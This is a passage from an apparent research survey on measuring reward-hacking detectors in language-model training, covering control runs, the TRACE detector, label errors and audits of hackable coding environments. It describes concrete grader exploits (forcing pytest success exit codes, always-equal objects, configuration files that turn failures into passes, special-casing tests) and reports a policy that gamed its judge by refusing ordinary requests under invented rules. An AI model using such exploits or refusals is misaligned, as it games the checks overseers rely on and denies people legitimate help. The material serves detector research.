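| Problems | Judge | Planted patterns | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Three core judges that patterns can fool | Yes | 9 | 7 |
| Hard | Three judges held out to test predictions | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Hard | xVerify | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Hard | Most easily fooled core judge | No | 3 | 0 |
| Easy | Three core judges that patterns can fool | Yes | 9 | 0 |
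| Easy | xVerify | Yes | 3 | 0 |

Exposure is a score meant to predict, before training, which pattern a policy will exploit first. It is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. It is calculated by multiplying the 256 responses in a step by the pattern's propensity (how often the policy produces it) and by the rate at which the judge accepts it. In a follow-up run, the policy falsely claimed authority for its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted this pattern 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the false claims of authority, as exposure predicted.

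The 24 core runs cover the four core judges, both levels of difficulty and three seeds. Each run has 14 patterns, which gives 336 combinations of run and pattern, and nine of these were exploited. Exposure separated those nine from the rest with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. Lyu and colleagues call the acceptance rate the judge's false positive rate, but it measures the judge's mistakes rather than a detector's false alarms. The AUROCs measure how well a researcher can forecast hacking before training, and don't show whether a detector can recognize it during a run.

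These figures depend partly on which controls the study included. The six xVerify runs supply 84 of the 327 unexploited combinations. xVerify accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, so all 84 rank below every exploited case on both exposure and acceptance rate. Without them, the AUROC would fall to about 0.965 for exposure and 0.915 for the acceptance rate. Including them does not raise the AUROC for propensity in the same way, because the xVerify runs started from the same policies as the others.

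### What each control rules out

In the xVerify runs, where the planted patterns almost never fool the grader, planting the patterns and then training was not enough to make them spread. An alarm in one of these runs would mean the detector was reacting to leftover planted text or to ordinary training. These runs come closest in the study to training on a gold reward. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy with a larger xVerify model as part of the grader and compared the rewards with correctness judgments from GPT-4o. The gap stayed below 0.004 throughout training. However, Lyu and colleagues tested xVerify only on known patterns, and a policy might discover others that fool it.

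The three runs without planted patterns keep the weak judge and the hard problems but start from a policy that hardly ever produces the exploits. They show that a weak judge and hard problems don't trigger the detector by themselves. In a separate test with another vulnerable judge, a policy without planted patterns produced five responses matching any pattern in 76,800 attempts.

On easy problems, the policy did submit exploits and the judges did accept them. Some patterns had an exposure as high as 9.4 rewarded exploits per step, yet none took hold. The judges already accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems, compared with 19% to 23% for hard ones. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

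√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

This comes to 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems and 1.7 to 2.0 on hard ones. The easy runs therefore show that occasional rewarded exploits are not enough to start a takeover. They are useful negatives for a detector that classifies whole runs, although problem difficulty may directly affect its score. They are not suitable negatives for a detector that classifies single responses, because it would be correct to flag an accepted "{".

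Six runs on hard problems also showed no exploitation, although they had planted patterns and judges that those patterns could fool. Hacking was possible in these runs, as it was in the LeetCode runs where it failed to develop, so neither set counts as controls.

### Positive controls

A detector that flags nothing in any negative-control run may be accurate or broken. A positive control, a run in which hacking is expected, helps to tell which. It also shows whether the training setup can produce hacking in the time available.

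Lyu and colleagues used R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned. In Huang and colleagues' earlier experiment, the judge's rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long strings of gibberish. In Lyu and colleagues' study, policies exploited the judge in all three runs on hard problems.

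Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge despite its high accuracy on ordinary answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, was 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned to make it. Yet policies exploited the original model in only one of three hard runs, and that model accepted "{" on 13% of problems, compared with 63% for the fine-tuned judge. A researcher looking for a positive control should therefore test candidate judges on actual exploits.

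Lyu and colleagues also built an artificial judge that accepted every answer outside the required box. The policy began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, so 300 steps were enough for hacking to develop when exploits were easy to find. The unseeded policy did not exploit R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B when trained with it. Training with a vulnerable judge therefore provides a positive control only if the policy also produces answers that fool the judge.

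### Limits of gold rewards

A policy can hack the gold measure itself. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a modern language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They used its ratings to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train policies. The policies' gold scores eventually collapsed, as in the earlier work, when the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, but rose to high levels when the smaller judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning.

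The best-scoring policy earned its score by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a rule that prohibited them, and then praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. The policy also won about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not help. A control run trained directly on this gold judge could learn the same trick, and anyone relying on the gold score would mislabel the run as clean.

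Gold rewards can also provide too little signal. When Arunkumar and colleagues moved to 14 real access policies, most decisions depended on only one or two features, and the starting model already scored 0.759. The gold-trained run received no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps. Such a control has the same weakness as a patched run with hardly any attainable reward. In their synthetic task, the hacked runs had more steps without a learning signal than the gold-trained runs, because nearly every hacked response earned full reward. The number of informative steps is worth reporting for both kinds of run.

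Errors in the gold reward can affect both the hack labels and the control runs. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based math checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unfamiliar format. If a researcher labels as a hack every response that the proxy accepts and the gold checker rejects, some honest answers will be mislabeled. Lyu and colleagues avoided most of this mislabeling by also requiring a known hacking pattern. Training on a rule-based checker would also teach the policy the format the checker accepts, such as putting every answer in a box. A detector might then separate control runs from hackable ones by their formatting.

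Random errors in the reward can make a control run get worse without any hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues trained two policies on a version of their gold reward that misread each feature with a probability of 15%. The true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in the other, with no sign of the padding found in hacked runs. A detector that looks for falling performance would have flagged both.

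For essays, medical advice and other open-ended work, no program can compute the right answer, so researchers need a substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the majority vote of a panel of judges on medical and science questions. A weaker grader agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time and a stronger one 92%, but the paper describes the panel as "not ground truth". Cases from a control run trained on the panel's votes would therefore count as non-hacking only by the panel's standards.

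The policy's own majority answer is a worse substitute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched the wrong majority. In another experiment, the accuracy of rewards based on the majority answer fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the proxy reward kept rising. A check at the start of training would have missed this decline, so researchers need to compare a substitute with independent labels throughout the control run.

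## Exploit-free tasks as controls within a hackable run

A patched run or a gold-trained run produces a second policy, which may differ from the hacking one in many ways. Mixing exploit-free tasks into the hackable run avoids this problem. At any checkpoint, the same weights produce both the hacking and the non-hacking cases, so policy drift can't explain a difference between the two groups. Differences between the tasks still can, so the comparison depends on how the researcher divides them.

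This control suits only detectors that score individual responses. A metric that describes the whole policy, such as average KL divergence, has one value per checkpoint. It gives both groups the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 whether or not it is useful for comparing runs.

### Dividing the tasks

1. Choose a loophole that can be added to or left out of any task, such as a leaked answer.
2. Sort the tasks into groups of similar source and difficulty, for example by how often the starting model solves them.
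3. Within each group, add the loophole to a random half of the tasks and keep this assignment throughout training.
4. Give both halves the same wording and format.
5. Hold some tasks of each kind out of training, so that memorized answers don't affect the test.
6. At each chosen checkpoint, sample responses to both kinds of task with the same settings and run the detector on all of them.

Assigning the loophole to tasks at random matters because task difficulty alone can change a detector's score. If only the hard tasks had the loophole, a detector that flagged long responses might appear to detect hacking.

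Step 4 can be awkward when, for example, the loophole is a problem ID that equals the correct answer. To keep the prompts similar, the researcher gives the exploit-free tasks IDs too, but uses numbers unrelated to the answers. A policy that has learned to copy the ID may copy these as well. Doing so earns no reward, but it can justify an alarm, as a failed exploit in a patched run can. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels such attempts as shortcuts whether or not they succeed.

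### How TRACE scores a response

Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested their detector, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), with several versions of this design. TRACE relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less reasoning than solving the task. It scores a response as follows:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several points, measured as a percentage of its length.
2. After each cut, end the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
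3. Calculate the average proxy reward of these early answers. In math, this is the share of five sampled answers that earn the reward. In code, it is the share of test cases that a single answer passes, or 1 if the answer exploits a loophole in the grader.
4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the starting policy's average.

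A constructed example with five cuts shows the difference between an honest solution and a copied answer:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Reward, copied answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1/2) = 0.275 for the honest solution.

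The "AUC" in TRACE's name is the area under a curve for a single response, with the amount of reasoning kept on the horizontal axis. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) calls this an AUROC, but it isn't one, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the detector is guessing. To find the AUROC of TRACE, a researcher would have to compare its scores across many hacking and non-hacking responses.

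The threshold in step 5 can become outdated during training. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to keep writing after it has found the answer, which raises the TRACE score of honest responses. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this inflation by comparing the trained and starting models on tasks without loopholes. Exploit-free tasks in the same run allow this comparison at every checkpoint. The threshold can also start too high if the starting policy already exploits some hints.

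### The TRACE experiments

The researchers built four loopholes, two in the prompt and two in the grader:

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer appears before the question, like a problem ID | Any negative answer earns the reward |
| Code | The prompt includes a solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the keyword "else" earns the reward |

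The researchers first trained comparison models in clean environments without these loopholes. They then trained models with each loophole until their reward exceeded that of the clean-trained model, and called these hacking models. The average TRACE score rose sharply in hacking models and stayed flat in clean-trained ones, while reasoning length and KL divergence moved in similar ways in both. When the researchers switched the training algorithm to GRPO, the clean-trained model's score fell. A falling control score makes the two models easier to tell apart, even if the effect of hacking is no larger.

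A model can earn its reward on a task with a loophole without using the loophole, so the researchers labeled responses with counterfactual tests. For loopholes in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and labeled the original response as hacking if the model then failed. For loopholes in the grader, they checked the same response with a correct grader.

The first comparison used the same prompts for the hacking and clean-trained models, all with the loophole present, and kept only rewarded responses. This prevents a detector from succeeding merely because one group of prompts contains a hint. But all the hacking cases came from one model and all the non-hacking cases from the other, so any other difference between the models could still help a detector tell the cases apart.

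Two further setups used a single model. In Setup 1, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only on tasks with the loophole in the prompt, then tested it on tasks with and without the loophole. The non-hacking group combined rewarded responses to exploit-free tasks with responses to loophole tasks that passed the counterfactual test. In Setup 2, only some of the training tasks had a loophole. In one run, about 25% had the leaked answer, and in another, 50% had the grader that accepted negative numbers.

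The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the TPR. The comparison detector is a language model that judges the written reasoning:

| Comparison | TRACE | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Setup 1, math | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Setup 1, code | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |
| Setup 2, math, both loopholes | Above 0.8 once hacking took hold | Lower |

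In the two-model comparison, TRACE's F1 was more than 65% higher than a 72-billion-parameter monitor's in math and more than 30% higher than a 32-billion-parameter monitor's in code. The monitor did especially badly when the policy reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer.

The type of loophole affects which detector looks better. In another experiment, the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, for example writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. The model took longer to learn this exploit and had to write out the calculation, which gave the monitor written evidence of the exploit.

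F1 does not show how often a detector raises false alarms, because it depends on the share of hacks in the test set. If a share π of the responses are hacks,

F1 = 2π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR + π)

Wang, Pham and colleagues reused the leaked-answer math task and found that hacking reached 92% by step 20. At that rate, a rule that flagged every response would have an F1 of 2 × 0.92/1.92, or about 0.96, and an FPR of 1. If 10% of responses were hacks, the same rule would have an F1 of 0.18. F1 scores from different checkpoints are therefore hard to compare.

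Setup 2 also did not assign its loopholes at random. The leaked answers were all in Olympiad problems, so the loophole tasks were probably harder than the others. This may have made TRACE look worse, because easier problems take less reasoning to solve honestly, which raises their TRACE scores. But a detector that reads text could gain an unfair advantage by recognizing Olympiad problems. For the grader loophole, the researchers paraphrased the instructions of the affected tasks to simulate a different data source, which gave both the policy and the detectors a clue to which tasks had the loophole.

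### Detecting the loophole instead of the hack

A detector may learn to recognize that a loophole is present without learning whether the model used it. Suppose that a policy responds to 500 tasks with a leaked answer and 500 without one. It hacks on 450 of the loophole tasks and solves the other 50 honestly. A detector that simply searches the prompt for the leaked answer gives these results:

| | Hacked | Honest, with loophole | Exploit-free |
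|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Flagged | 450 | 50 | 0 |

The TPR is 1 and the overall FPR is 50/550, or about 9%. Each hacked response outscores the 500 responses to exploit-free tasks and ties with the 50 honest responses to loophole tasks, so the AUROC is (500 + 25)/550, or about 0.95. On loophole tasks alone, the FPR is 1 and the AUROC is 0.5. The detector would appear perfect if only the exploit-free responses were used as negatives, so reporting the FPR for honest responses to loophole tasks separately is important.

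This problem occurs in Terminal-Wrench, the dataset of command-line agent records used in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. The dataset's creators added text to the prompt to encourage hacking. When that text was visible, a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions had an AUROC of about 0.97. The creators also supplied versions with the text removed and the agents' messages rewritten, but a language-model judge found that 1,246 of these 3,632 records still mentioned the hacking assignment. It found only 2 such mentions among 2,378 records in which agents had the same encouragement but earned no reward by hacking. A detector could have used the leftover mentions to identify hacks, so the researchers removed those records.

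The negatives were 2,376 of the records without a rewarded hack. The agent solved the task legitimately in 1,164 of these and earned no reward in the other 1,212, some of which may be failed exploits. These are harder negatives than records of agents that never received the encouragement, because hacking was an option.

In the TRACE experiments, the clean-trained model's score stayed flat on prompts with a leaked answer, which suggests that the leaked answer alone does not trigger the detector. This test is limited because the clean-trained model never learned to use the leaked answer. A hacking model that can solve a problem honestly might still copy the leaked answer when forced to answer early, which would give its honest response a high TRACE score.

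An additional check is to run the detector on the starting policy's responses to both kinds of task. If the policy hasn't learned to hack, an AUROC well above 0.5 means the detector has found a difference between the tasks. Wang, Joshi and colleagues plotted TRACE scores for their Setup 2 model before and after it learned the loophole. The hacking and non-hacking responses formed separate groups only afterward.

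### Honest solutions to tasks with loopholes

The hardest useful test for a detector is to distinguish a hack from an honest solution to the same task. Wang, Pham and colleagues labeled a response as non-hacking only if the model answered correctly with both the right and the wrong hint, and they did not add exploit-free tasks. On math, TRACE reached an F1 of at most 0.53 at early checkpoints, far below its score in Setup 1. The harder negatives may partly explain the drop, but the researchers also used different test problems and focused on the period before hacking became dominant.

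Hacked and non-hacking responses were similar in length on a set of logic questions from the law school admission test. At step 5, hacked responses averaged 2,382 characters and 56.4 sentences, while non-hacking ones averaged 2,263 characters and 54.6 sentences. This suggests that length would not be a useful clue, although the non-hacking group had only 32 responses.

These logic questions have no exploit-free version because the loophole is the multiple-choice format, which lets the model earn reward by guessing. Removing the answer options would change the task, and the researchers note that a clean training condition is not well defined here. Instead, they asked GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning supported the answer.

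Deng and colleagues label every response to their loophole tasks as "hack", "correct" or "other". They built a second environment from the same LeetCode problems as the run_tests() environment. Its prompt asks for minimal code that passes the examples shown, and its loophole is a check that runs only those examples. A hack there must pass every example and none of the other reference tests, so a program that passes the examples and half of the other tests is labeled "other". Leaving such programs out of the evaluation makes hacks easier to separate from correct responses, so a detector would probably look more accurate than it would in use.

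Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 records of Qwen3-8B attempting programming problems, using prompts that permitted shortcuts such as deleting a failing test. They computed an AUROC for each of the 239 test problems with at least one shortcut and one honest attempt, then averaged the results. A detector can't raise its score by learning which problems are easy to exploit, because each AUROC compares only attempts at the same problem.

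A language-model judge's AUROC fell from 0.922 on the pooled data to 0.785 when averaged within problems. Part of the drop comes from giving each problem equal weight, since 155 of the 239 problems let the model edit the tests. The judge scored 0.672 on those problems, compared with 0.995 on problems with read-only tests. Researchers should therefore report results for each type of environment as well as the average.

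Quan and colleagues make a similar comparison within data sources. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled data and an average of 0.943 within sources, while GPT-5 Nano had 0.817 on the pooled data and 0.857 within sources. Pooling can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

To check whether their detectors depended on the permission to take shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues removed it from the prompt for the read-only tests and collected 4,000 new attempts, of which only 37 were shortcuts. With thresholds that gave an FPR of 1% on the main test set, six versions of their own detector and a competing one flagged 0.1% to 0.4% of the honest attempts and 70% to 87% of the shortcuts. When they removed only the phrase "by any means necessary" from the prompt for editable tests, the FPR was 1.5% to 3.0%. The detectors still worked, but the same thresholds gave different FPRs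 with different prompts.

Honest solutions to hackable tasks become scarce as hacking spreads. If 92% of 400 rewarded responses are hacks, only 32 are honest, which is too few to measure an FPR of a few percent. Those 32 are also likely to come from the easiest tasks. Exploit-free tasks keep supplying non-hacking cases throughout training, so it makes sense to use both sources and report them separately.

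### Steps before hacking begins

The early steps of a hackable run can also serve as non-hacking cases, but a researcher must first decide when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues, whose rubric-based study adds a 0.5 bonus for a chosen feature, defined the onset by two signals: the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the rewarded feature. They smoothed both signals over five steps and set thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 for the gap and 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% for the share. For each of the 12 pairs of thresholds, they found the first step at which both signals reached them. The most common of these steps is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest form an interval around it.

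The table below compares these onsets with the predictions of three detectors. The first, RHDA-Plus, is the researchers' own agent, which searches the training log with analysis tools. The second is the coding agent Claude Code, running the small Haiku model, and the third is a monitor that judges samples of reasoning.

| Task and rewarded feature | Reference onset (interval) | RHDA-Plus | Claude Code, Haiku | Reasoning monitor |
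|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, specific words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 150 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 331 | 283 |
| Medical, specific words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 100 | No alarm |
| Medical, friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 101 | No alarm |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 158 | No alarm |

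Across all eight detectors, 14 of the 42 predicted onsets fall before the reference interval. Most are early by fewer than 50 steps, but Claude Code with Haiku is 302 steps early in one run. The detectors worked on the completed logs, so they could see later hacking and trace it back too far, which differs somewhat from raising a false alarm during training. A stricter test would give a detector only the log up to a step well before the onset and count any alarm as false.

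The researchers treated the first 60 steps of every run as free of hacking. The rewarded features sometimes appeared in those steps by chance, which makes the steps a useful test for detectors that search for a particular word or phrase. Steps just before the onset are less reliable as negatives. With a bonus of 0.5, a reward gap slightly below 0.08 means that almost 16% of responses may already earn the bonus. These steps could serve as negatives for a detector that classifies whole checkpoints, but not for one that classifies responses. Steps within the interval are ambiguous and best excluded from both groups, which removes more than 140 steps from the format run.

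Even a clean set of early steps is confounded with time in training, because a detector that responds to drift, rising reward or changes in style will separate early steps from late ones. The two runs in which the policy never discovered the bonus would help, because they contain late steps without widespread hacking, although an exploit would still have earned reward in those runs.

Responses to exploit-free tasks can be compared with responses to loophole tasks from the same late training steps. Suppose a detector's average score on loophole tasks rises from 0.20 before the onset of hacking to 0.70 afterward, while its average on exploit-free tasks rises from 0.20 to 0.45. If training affects scores on both kinds of task equally, half of the rise on loophole tasks is not caused by hacking on them. A threshold of 0.40 might produce almost no false alarms in the early steps, but after the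 onset it would flag an exploit-free response with an average score.

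## Checking that controls are clean and positives are real

The calculations so far assume that no control case is a hack and that every positive case is one. But a patched environment may contain a second loophole, and a labeling rule may match exploit code that never ran. Even a few wrong labels can badly distort a low false positive rate.

### How label errors distort the curve

Suppose that a share *e* of the supposed control cases are actually hacks, and that the detector flags them as often as it flags other hacks. The measured FPR is then a weighted average:

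measured FPR = (1 − *e*) × FPR + *e* × TPR

With a true FPR of 2%, a TPR of 90% and an *e* of 5%, the measured FPR is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 90% = 6.4%, more than three times the true rate. Even a detector that never raised a false alarm would appear to have an FPR of 4.5%.

If a share *d* of the supposed hacks are not hacks, the matching formula is

measured TPR = (1 − *d*) × TPR + *d* × FPR

With a *d* of 10%, the same detector's TPR would appear to be 81.2%. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) calls this arrangement, in which each observed group is a mixture of the two true groups, a mutual contamination model. The formulas hold at every threshold, so the errors pull the whole ROC curve toward the diagonal. A result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives the effect on the area under it:

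measured AUROC = 1/2 + (1 − *d* − *e*) × (AUROC − 1/2)

With *d* at 10% and *e* at 5%, a true AUROC of 0.95 would appear to be about 0.88.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, showed that researchers can correct a ROC curve if they know how contaminated each group is. Solving the two equations above gives

FPR = [(1 − *d*) × measured FPR − *e* × measured TPR] / (1 − *d* − *e*)

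In the first example, where *d* is zero, the correction gives the true FPR of 2% if the researcher correctly estimates *e* as 5%. An estimate of 3% gives an FPR of 3.8%, and an estimate of 7% gives 0.1%. The correction is useful for testing how much label errors could matter, but it can't replace clean controls.

The formula also assumes that the mislabeled hacks are typical, but hacks that a labeling rule misses may be subtler than most. If the detector caught only 30% of them, the measured FPR would be 3.4%, and the formula would return a negative number. Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is. If the labeling rule and the detector search for the same strings, they will miss the same hacks, which will then count as correct negatives.

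Label quality can also vary within one evaluation. Quan and colleagues took their labels from existing datasets and warn that a dataset with noisier labels may look harder for detectors than it is.

Sometimes the definition of a hack causes false alarms. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a monitor that reads automatically optimized prompts and flags those that describe a hack. A prompt counted as a negative if the model following it hacked at most 20% of the time. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the monitor flagged 30 of 56 negatives, an FPR of 54%, compared with 4% and 5% on two other tasks. Most of these false alarms were prompts that the monitor had correctly read as telling the model to hack, but the model did not reliably obey them.

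Since the training record alone can't show which accepted responses are hacks, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves, the following checks bring in outside evidence:

1. Search the control environment for leftover loopholes.
2. Grade saved responses with both a leaky grader, which has the loophole, and a strict one, which does not.
3. Require a known exploit mechanism before labeling a response as a hack.
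4. Read a random sample of both groups by hand.

### Searching for leftover loopholes

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often coding environments accept wrong solutions. The main audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, and these were spread across 14 of the 49 tasks.

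A passing patch may be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the gold patch in two stages. The first stage compared the changed lines, ignoring spacing and comments, and eliminated three tasks whose only passing patches were copies of the gold patch or differed from it trivially. That left 20 patches on 11 tasks.

In the second stage, a language model wrote probe scripts that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Each script ran twice with the gold patch, to eliminate inputs with unstable results, and once with the candidate patch. Eighteen candidates behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input, and each of the 11 tasks had at least one such candidate. One of them skipped the fix whenever it detected that a particular test was running.

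The audit therefore counted 11 of 49 tasks as hackable, or 22.4%. Its first version, from June 2026, had reported 14 tasks, or 28.6%, because it lacked the comparison with the gold patch. The count also depends on the attacker and on what qualifies as a wrong patch:

| Attacker | What counts as hackable | Tasks out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Any difference from the gold patch | 11 (22.4%) |
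| Claude Sonnet 4 | A person judged the patch to be a hack | 8 (16.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A difference on an input that the bug report describes | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | Any difference from the gold patch | 28, 29 and 28 (57.8% on average) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, three runs | Any difference from the gold patch | 14, 18 and 15 (32.0% on average) |

The stricter definitions matter because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Using a stronger attacker is also important, since a failed search doesn't rule out hacks that another attacker could find. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 different tasks across its three runs with the gold patch, more than in any single run. It therefore makes sense to test a control environment with an attacker at least as capable as the policy, and to repeat the search.

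New tests written to repair hackable tasks should be checked like any other patch, by replaying the exploits and reference solutions against them. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch. Such tests would fail honest work in a control run. In one version of the procedure, a language-model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

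The script that runs these checks can also go wrong. One of Rajan's scripts silently dropped the parts of a patch that did not fit the code and ran the tests anyway. An exploit may fail in a patched environment just because the script did not install the exploit properly.

Contamination also occurs in training data that was not designed to contain hacks. Rajan examined 873 agent records that were included in a public training set because they passed tests. In 169 of them, the agent's patch behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the bug report. Reviews by different models put the share of wrong fixes between 6.4% and 10.5%. Many of these were partial or careless repairs rather than hacks, but some were blatant hacks, such as code that recognized the exact path the test checked.

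### Leaky and strict grading

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied whether hacks spread from one coding agent to others, so they needed reliable labels for large numbers of programs. Their leaky grader uses pytest, a common Python testing tool, which runs the submitted code and loads any extra files that come with it. This allows three known exploits. A submission can end the test process with a success code, return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, or include a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

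The strict grader loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function on the same inputs and compares the output as text. It doesn't use pytest. Hu and colleagues label a program as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of the known exploits, passes the leaky grader and fails the strict one.

| Known exploit in the code | Leaky grader | Strict grader | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
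| Yes | Pass | Fail | Confirmed hack |
| Yes | Pass | Pass | Usually a correct solution with an unnecessary exploit |
| Yes | Fail | Fail | Failed exploit |
| No | Pass | Fail | Unknown exploit or an error by the strict grader |
| No | Pass | Pass | Honest solution or memorized test answers |

Code inspection alone can't confirm that a positive is real, because the exploit might never run, might not affect the grade, or might be unnecessary because the solution is correct. A program that fails the strict grader isn't necessarily a hack either, since that grader can reject programs for unrelated reasons, such as an unexpected answer format. When the loophole is a leaked answer, there is no exploit code to find, and counterfactual tests like those used with TRACE can replace code inspection.

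Hu and colleagues read 400 randomly chosen confirmed hacks, 200 for each of two exploits, and agreed with every label, which is good evidence that the positives are real. They did not report a similar check of the programs labeled as non-hacks, and the labeling rule misses at least one kind of hack. Both graders use the same test inputs, so a program that stores the expected answers passes both. Some of the trained Qwen models wrote such programs, which made up most of their passes under the strict grader. A detector that correctly flagged these programs would be scored as raising false alarms, because they are labeled as non-hacks.

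Testing programs on hidden inputs would expose most stored answers, but it can also make honest solutions look like hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that some honest solutions pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones because they don't generalize. It also found hacks that failed even the visible tests. These failed hacks need a separate label, because requiring a pass from the leaky grader would exclude them from the positives.

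Researchers can also apply both graders to saved responses from control runs. If a policy trained with the strict grader writes a program that meets all three conditions, the exploit earned no reward in training but would have worked in the hackable environment. It makes sense to report the FPR with and without such cases.

### Why a broad alarm is not a verdict

Large evaluations often begin with a quick search for suspicious behavior. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) used rules to search the records of a small coding agent working on SWE-bench Verified, and flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts. Language-model judges then read the flagged records and confirmed 31 of the 546 (5.7%) as hacking attempts. The main text gives somewhat different percentages, so these counts are best treated as approximate.

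The rules flagged so much because honest programmers do many of the same things as cheats. An agent may download a file from a code-hosting site because the bug report links to it. It may read old versions of the code to find out when a bug appeared, which is ordinary debugging, but reading a later version that contains the fix is cheating. It may edit a test file that the hidden tests will replace, usually to add a test for its own fix. Kim and colleagues use these three signals only to select records for review, not to reach a verdict of hacking.

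Suppose a researcher skipped the review and used all 546 flagged attempts as positives. Of those labels, 515 would be wrong, so *d* would be 94%. A detector with a true TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% would appear to have a TPR of only 7%.

Removing every flagged attempt from the controls would instead make the measured FPR too low, because it would discard 515 honest attempts that look suspicious and are the most likely to cause false alarms. The judges also did not review the 1,953 unflagged attempts, so the 31 confirmed cases don't show how many hacks the rules missed.

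The judges record separately whether an attempt was present and whether it could have affected the reward. For example, weakening a test that the grader later replaces is an attempt that can't affect the reward. The final verdicts still need checking. In one record, the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub, submitted nearly the same change and earned full reward. The appendix presents this as a confirmed effective hack, but the main text reports that no hack led to a solved task.

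### Reading the disputed cases

Reading a sample by hand can reveal errors that every automated check shares. If a researcher reads 200 randomly chosen control responses and finds no hacks, the 95% upper limit on *e* is about 1.5%. For a detector with a TPR of 90%, hacks remaining among the controls could then account for up to about 1.3 percentage points of the measured FPR. The researcher should not know the detector's scores, and the sample should come from several runs.

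*EvilGenie* reviewed only the cases that at least one of its detection methods flagged and assumed the rest were honest. This gives a human-checked FPR, but a hack that every method missed is not counted as a positive, so the TPR can be too high.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's activation-based detector, the Representational Effective Theory (RET) monitor, shows how much the treatment of disputed cases can matter. A text search of the final answers for three known exploits, without running the code, labeled 278 of the 553 test responses as hacking and 275 as honest. The monitor caught every hack, and ten of its 14 false alarms were on responses with passages marked as related to hacking. The FPR depends on the treatment of such disputed cases:

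| Treatment of disputed responses | Hacking responses | Honest responses | False alarms | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
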